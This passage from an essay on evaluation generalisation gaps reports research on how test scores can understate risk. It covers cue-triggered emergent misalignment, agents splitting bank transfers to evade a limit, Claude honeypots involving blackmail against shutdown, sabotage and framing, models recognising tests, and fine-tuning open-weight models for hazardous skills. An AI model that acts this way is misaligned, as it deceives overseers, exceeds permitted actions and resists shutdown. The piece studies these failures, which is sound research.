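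The individual figures call for caution. BabyAI training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score by 18 points but raised the smaller model's by 13. An explanation based only on how the two environments differ would have to account for both results. Of the 40 transfers between environments at the two model sizes, 12 were losses, most of them small. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) gives a more pessimistic account of a similar experiment, in which reinforcement learning greatly improved agents in their training environment but often made them worse in others. It compares training environments by ranking the resulting agents in each unfamiliar environment and adding up the ranks. This identifies the training environment that does the least harm, but ranks don't measure the gap in points between an agent and one trained for the target.

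Neither table is enough to determine whether reinforcement learning transfers better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Xi and colleagues cite several earlier studies, including one by Chu and others from 2025, in support of the view that it does, and note that most such work concerns tasks with a single response instead of a series of actions. A fair comparison would need a separate oracle for each method, trained on the target task with that method. Suppose an SFT model scores 30% on a task with new rules and a reinforcement-learned model scores 50%. If a model trained on that task with SFT also scores only 30%, the shift did not lower the first SFT model's score, and SFT is a poor way to learn the task.

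#### Longer texts and new subjects

Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the performance lost to a distribution shift by changing the harness, the program that manages a model's input and tools. In one harness, the Recursive Language Model, a long text stays outside the model's input. The model writes code that passes short pieces of the text to fresh copies of the model and combines their answers. After training on a file of 787 questions, the model sorted them into categories in batches of 20, using 41 calls. On a file of 6,374 questions, it wrote much the same program and made 321 calls. The pieces stayed the same size, so the larger task gave each copy a familiar problem.

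With this harness, reinforcement learning on short tasks also improved performance on versions 2 to 64 times as long, and scores on the long tasks rose roughly in step with scores on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often learned the short tasks faster but improved less on the long ones. These curves compare scores on two tests of different difficulty, so they do not show the cost of the shift as defined above.

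A later experiment in the paper comes closer to including a target-trained model. The researchers trained the Recursive Language Model with reinforcement learning on either the short tasks or a set of synthetic tasks, then tested it on eight demanding benchmarks. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, had designed the synthetic tasks after seeing a separate portion of each benchmark. These tasks used different texts but called for the same solution strategies, so they are a stand-in for target data rather than a sample of it.

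| Starting model | Average before training | After short tasks | After synthetic tasks | Share recovered by short tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.3 | 22.3 | 25.0 | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.1 | 48.5 | 52.9 | 35% |

Training on short, general tasks produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from tailored training in the weaker model and about a third in the stronger one. But the ceiling is uncertain, because Qwen3.8-27B averaged 58.5 when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on worked solutions to synthetic tasks. Against that score, the short tasks recovered only 19% of the gain. The larger figure is the better estimate of how much the shift reduces the gain, because it compares two models trained by reinforcement learning. The 19% also reflects the benefit of a different training method.

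### Why correct labels do not make a target-trained oracle

Some studies use "oracle" for any model trained with correct labels, whatever questions it trained on. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a model can train itself by judging its own answers. It uses puzzles in which the model must work out whether each person always tells the truth or always lies. Each additional person doubles the number of possible answers, from 4 with two people to 256 with eight.

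Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, attempted the training puzzles several times. In one run, the model labelled its own attempts right or wrong, and in another, a program labelled them by comparing them with the true solutions. Both runs used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of attempts, one marked right and one marked wrong, and makes the one marked right more probable relative to the other. The self-labelled run used puzzles with two or three people, and the other run appears to have used the same puzzles. The table gives the percentage scores after one round of training.

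| Model | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| Trained on its own judgements | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Trained with correct labels | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |

Qi and colleagues study the gap between the last two rows, which averages 5.9 points. This gap measures how much the model lost by relying on its own judgement. It does not measure how much performance drops from small puzzles to large ones, because neither model was trained on large ones.

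Reading across the last row is also misleading. The score falls by 57 points between the smallest and largest puzzles, but the starting model's score fell by 52. The gain from training shrank much less, from 16.4 points to 11.1. To judge whether 11.1 points is a lot, one would need to compare it with the gain of a model trained with correct labels on other puzzles with six to eight people. Training on small puzzles would have recovered 76% of that model's gain if it scored 25%, but only 22% if it scored 60%. In the published results, a round of self-judged training followed by a round with correct labels raised the score on the largest puzzles to 30.2%, so 21.4% was not the limit.

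Training questions and their labels can come from different sources. The majority-vote method of Zuo and colleagues trained on test questions without correct labels, while the label oracle here had correct labels but apparently only for small puzzles. A target-trained oracle needs questions from the target distribution, and it should also have correct labels if it is to serve as a ceiling.

### Comparing different starting models

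The three-model design keeps the starting model fixed and varies its preparation. Train-before-test, which the essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems recommends, instead gives different starting models the same preparation. In effect, researchers turn each model into a target-trained oracle and compare the oracles.

The two procedures can rank models differently. Suppose that after training on algebra, model A scores 60% on a geometry test and model B scores 66%. After training on geometry, A scores 72% and B scores 70%. Train-before-test puts A ahead by two points, and A is the better choice for a developer who has geometry problems to train on. But A loses 12 points when it is trained on algebra instead, and B loses only 4. That leaves B ahead, so B is the better choice for someone who can't train the model on the kind of problems it will meet. Train-before-test is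 designed to remove the effect of unequal preparation as a distortion, but a study of generalisation needs to measure that effect.

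## How can good test scores lead evaluators to underestimate risk?

Generalisation risk is the chance that a model behaves worse in use than its evaluation suggests. This can happen in three main ways. The model may be less reliable on unfamiliar questions than on those in the test. It may remain as competent as it was in testing but break rules that it followed there. Or it may be capable of more than the test showed, which matters when the capability is dangerous and other people can train the model further.

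The OPG detects all three poorly because the ordinary model and the oracle take the same test. If the test leaves out the situations in which a model misbehaves, both models score well and the gap between them is near zero.

### Reliability

An evaluator who sees a score of 90% on a mathematics test may expect the model to get about 90% of its users' problems right. That is a fair estimate if the users' problems resemble the test. A near-zero OPG shows that, with this training recipe, training on the test questions would have barely raised the model's score. A large gap could have warned of poor performance even on problems like those in the test.

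The near-zero gap gives no evidence about unfamiliar ground. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model's skill is broad or narrow. If the training and test questions come from one pool, a model of either kind might have a near-zero gap 90% of the time. After seeing such a gap, the probability that the skill is narrow is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5,

the same as before. A test on a different kind of question would be more informative. If a narrow model failed it 80% of the time and a broad one 10% of the time, a failure would raise the probability of narrow skill from 50% to 89%.

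*Rethinking RL Evaluation* warns that models that score well on benchmarks but generalise poorly may pose risks in real use, especially in work that depends on reasoning. This warning rests on the paper's stress tests, not on the near-zero gap. The agent experiments by Xi and colleagues give a better idea of how wrong an evaluator could be, because their models' gains carried over well to harder tasks but barely to new environments.

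### Conduct that depends on the situation

A model can misbehave in some situations without losing any skill. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on a mixture of good and bad examples. Earlier work had found that training a model to write insecure code without telling the user could also lead it to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misconduct emergent misalignment.

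In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of them were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and was as accurate as before on the truthfulness test TruthfulQA. But when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

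The effect was stronger when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. The researchers then added an instruction to format each answer as Python code. With this instruction and only 20% insecure code in the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time.

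The danger in use depends on how often the cue appears. If q is the share of requests that contain it, r₁ the rate of misconduct with the cue and r₀ the rate without it, then

rate in use = (1 − q) × r₀ + q × r₁.

Suppose the cue appears in 1% of requests, and the model answers badly in 22.3% of requests with the cue (r₁) and in none without it (r₀). In use, it would then give bad answers to about 0.22% of all requests, or about 2,200 per million. A test without the cue would find none of these, however many questions it contained. Even a test of 800 requests drawn at random from real use would have a 17% chance of finding no bad answers.

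Further training on good examples may not fully remove the problem. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, the rate of bad answers with the coding instruction fell to 0.41%, which was still ten times the rate without it. But they collected 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three training runs, so the difference is between roughly ten bad answers in 2,400 and one. The experiments with mixed data are much stronger evidence that standard tests can miss a conditional problem.

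All these experiments used SFT, so they don't establish how often reinforcement learning produces the same problem. One experiment came closer to reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts, by training GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately false answers to trivia questions. The researchers included an instruction to answer falsely in each training example, hoping to keep the model from becoming dishonest in general. When they later gave the model that instruction with unrelated questions, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others that found misalignment limited to certain contexts after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

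Measuring conduct is harder than checking a mathematical answer, because another language model usually judges the responses. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or threshold substantially changes the amount of emergent misalignment measured in the same responses. Some apparent misconduct may also be a general loss of ability. The paper's benchmark therefore measures eight kinds of misconduct before and after fine-tuning, compares each harmful training set with a similar harmless one, and reports capability separately.

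### From conversation to action

The change from chat to agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to act, is a distribution shift that matters in practice. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two older models the same requests with and without access to a simulated banking tool. The rules prohibited transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger payment to get round the limit. A violation meant giving advice that broke the rules when the model had no tool, and attempting or completing a prohibited transfer when it did. The table gives the percentage of violations.

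| Type of request | Llama 3.1: text only | Llama 3.1: with tool | Mistral 7B: text only | Mistral 7B: with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 0 | 85 | 0 | 76 |
| Request that needs arithmetic | 0 | 82 | 18 | 57 |
| Claimed administrative authority | 0 | 44 | 2 | 26 |
| Emergency | 0 | 12 | 18 | 18 |

For Llama, text-only testing would have missed the problem completely. In one example, it refused in text to transfer $2,000, but when given the tool it made two transfers of $1,000. Mistral's results are more mixed. The paper's abstract describes both models as fully compliant without tools, but when the request described an emergency, Mistral broke the rules equally often with and without tools.

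The experiment covers one task in one simulated bank, and it can't separate bad conduct from poor skill. Llama broke the rules in 63% of plain requests, which involved no emergency, claimed authority or misleading description, so it may have been bad at applying the limit while using a tool. The result for a bank would be the same either way, but the remedy might differ.

A target-trained comparison could measure how much safety the shift from chat to action costs. Researchers would give one copy of a model safety training in conversations and another copy the same amount of safety training in agentic tasks. They would then test both on agentic tasks that neither had seen. The cost of the shift would be

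rate of misconduct after chat training − rate of misconduct after agentic training.

Evaluators would also need to test both copies on ordinary work, since a model that refused every task would have a misconduct rate of zero.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a similar case. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in "honeypots", fictional situations that tempt a model to do wrong. In one, a model with access to a company's email learns that it will be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this training was enough when people used the models mainly for chat, but not once models began to act as agents.

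They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 further SFT on different sets of examples. The table shows the average misconduct rate on three honeypot tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, with responses that avoid the misconduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with responses that also give good ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
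| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations that advise users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In terms of the three-model design, the models trained on similar honeypots are target-trained oracles, and the model trained on advice is source-trained. The 85-million-token oracle and the advice-trained model each reduced misconduct by about 21 percentage points, so the gap between them was close to zero. This comparison depends heavily on how well the oracle was trained. Training on the first honeypot set reduced misconduct by only 7 points, and compared with that oracle, the advice-trained model would have recovered 300% of the gain.

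The results also complicate the explanation that Claude 4 had too little agentic safety training. If conversations about ethical dilemmas can fix the problem, the lack of tools in the original training can't be the whole cause. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions to conversations that never required tools, and made the accompanying instructions more varied. Misconduct on the honeypots then fell slightly faster. The model trained this way is not a target-trained oracle either, because it did not practise acting as an agent.

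Besides running the honeypot tests, Kutasov and colleagues put the models through an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which looks for a wider range of misconduct. The advice-trained model had the best overall result. Training on similar honeypots lowered misconduct on the honeypot tests but did not reduce it on separate audit measures. A developer who saw only the honeypot scores, where the gap was near zero, would have thought the two kinds of training equally good.

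If a developer releases a model trained on examples that resemble a safety test, the model's good score may no longer indicate good conduct elsewhere. A research oracle doesn't pose this risk. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic used the honeypot training in only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They report that Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. The later models also differed from it in other ways, so the controlled comparison with Sonnet 4 is better evidence.

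Anthropic's comparison is limited because the honeypot and advice sets differ in size and in how the researchers wrote the responses. The researchers also didn't train any copy of the model on the test scenarios, so the experiment can't show how much of an improvement would come from having seen them. Anthropic designed the training and the assessments. The researchers acknowledge that their audits can't rule out harmful actions in situations they didn't test.

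### Models that recognise a test

A model could also behave differently in testing than in use because it can tell them apart. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier findings that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of its alignment and often understood their exact purpose.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for the same distinction in the internal activity of six models. It trained a simple classifier on that activity to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. For every model, the classifier achieved an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This means that, given one random prompt of each kind, the classifier scores the test prompt higher more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

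The classifier's success doesn't show that the models behave better when they detect a test. The classifier may also have relied on differences in wording or format that have little to do with being tested. But if a model did behave better during tests, an oracle comparison could easily fail to reveal it. The ordinary model and the oracle would both recognise the test and behave well, so the gap between them would be near zero. To find the problem, evaluators would have to compare how each model behaves in the test with how it behaves on requests it could not distinguish from real ones.

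### What a model could do after more training

A low score on a test of dangerous skills is reassuring only if the model could not easily do better. A model that is unfamiliar with a task may have much more skill than its score shows. Wang and Heckel tested models on diagnosing patients from their history, examination and test results. The models then practised as in the MATH-500 experiment, starting with one case whose diagnosis was known. Accuracy rose from 21.9% to 42.3% for Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, and from 69.4% to 86% for MedGemma-3-4B, a medical version. After practice, two small Qwen models did about as well as human doctors.

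Their mathematics results also suggest that direct testing can understate a model's ability. In published scores, models that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning averaged 27 points higher than their starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The difference almost disappeared after all the models received the same training for the tests. Part of the original difference may be due to different test set-ups, because the scores from before this training came from other papers. Still, an evaluator who tested only the starting model would have badly underestimated what a modest amount of further training could produce.

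This is a particular concern with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to estimate how dangerous a capable attacker could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They could not learn this by testing the version planned for release, because its scores partly reflected refusals, which an attacker could train away. So they fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with the original version, other companies' open-weight models and OpenAI's closed model o3.

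On average, the fine-tuned model scored lower than o3, which OpenAI had rated below the "High" level of risk in its safety framework. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models but would not substantially advance them. This result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

The fine-tuned model is close to a target-trained oracle whose target is a hazardous field. Its score estimates a ceiling, and the training recipe limits that score just as it limited the oracles' scores on MATH. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why their estimate might be too low. Their training data were small and incomplete, the tools they gave the model were fairly simple, and further pre-training might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning could not. An attacker with a better recipe might therefore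 get more capability from the same model.

Wang and Heckel's medical experiment shows that a poor training recipe can make a model's best achievable performance look much lower than it is. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with majority voting and left out the single case with a known diagnosis, the model answered "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses and was only 25.0% accurate. When they included that case, the same model did much better. An evaluator who had tried only the failed recipe could have concluded that the model could not learn the task.

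A ceiling that is too low directly weakens any claim that a model can't reach a dangerous level. The comparison with other open-weight models, which measures relative risk, is more cautious because Wallace and colleagues gave only gpt-oss the special training. The other models would probably have improved too, so the comparison likely overstates how much gpt-oss adds to what attackers already have.

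### When test scores do carry over

Scores on unseen questions are still useful, because they often predict something about performance on other kinds of question. Wang and Heckel ranked models from several companies on GSM8K and on a set of altered GSM8K problems, and the two rankings were very similar even without extra training. The correlation between the models' results on GSM8K and on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, was 0.58 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship). It rose to 0.91 after the models received extra training for each test, so much of the original disagreement seems to have come from unequal familiarity with the tests.

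A ranking is less useful for judging risk than for choosing a model. If three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on one test and 50%, 40% and 30% on another, their order is the same, but all of them are much less reliable on the second. Also, the correlation of 0.91 is for models that were trained on both tests, so the relevant figure for someone who plans to use a model without further training is 0.58.

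Safe conduct can also carry over to new settings. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) tested a defence against attacks on tool-using agents. The researchers prepared it with only 55 file-handling tasks, then tried it in eight other settings, including databases, shopping sites and a command-line terminal. Attacks succeeded 41.0% to 63.4% of the time without a defence, depending on the model, and 0.0% to 6.8% of the time with this one. So a defence designed for the new settings could have lowered the overall success rate by at most another 6.8 points. The advice that improved Claude's conduct in the honeypots also transferred successfully, from conversations to agentic tasks.

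The OPG results in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* come from small models and may not apply to the most capable ones. A larger model might memorise test questions from fewer attempts, which would widen the gap. It might also solve almost the whole test before training, so the oracle would have little to gain and the gap would stay small however well or badly the model performs on other tasks.
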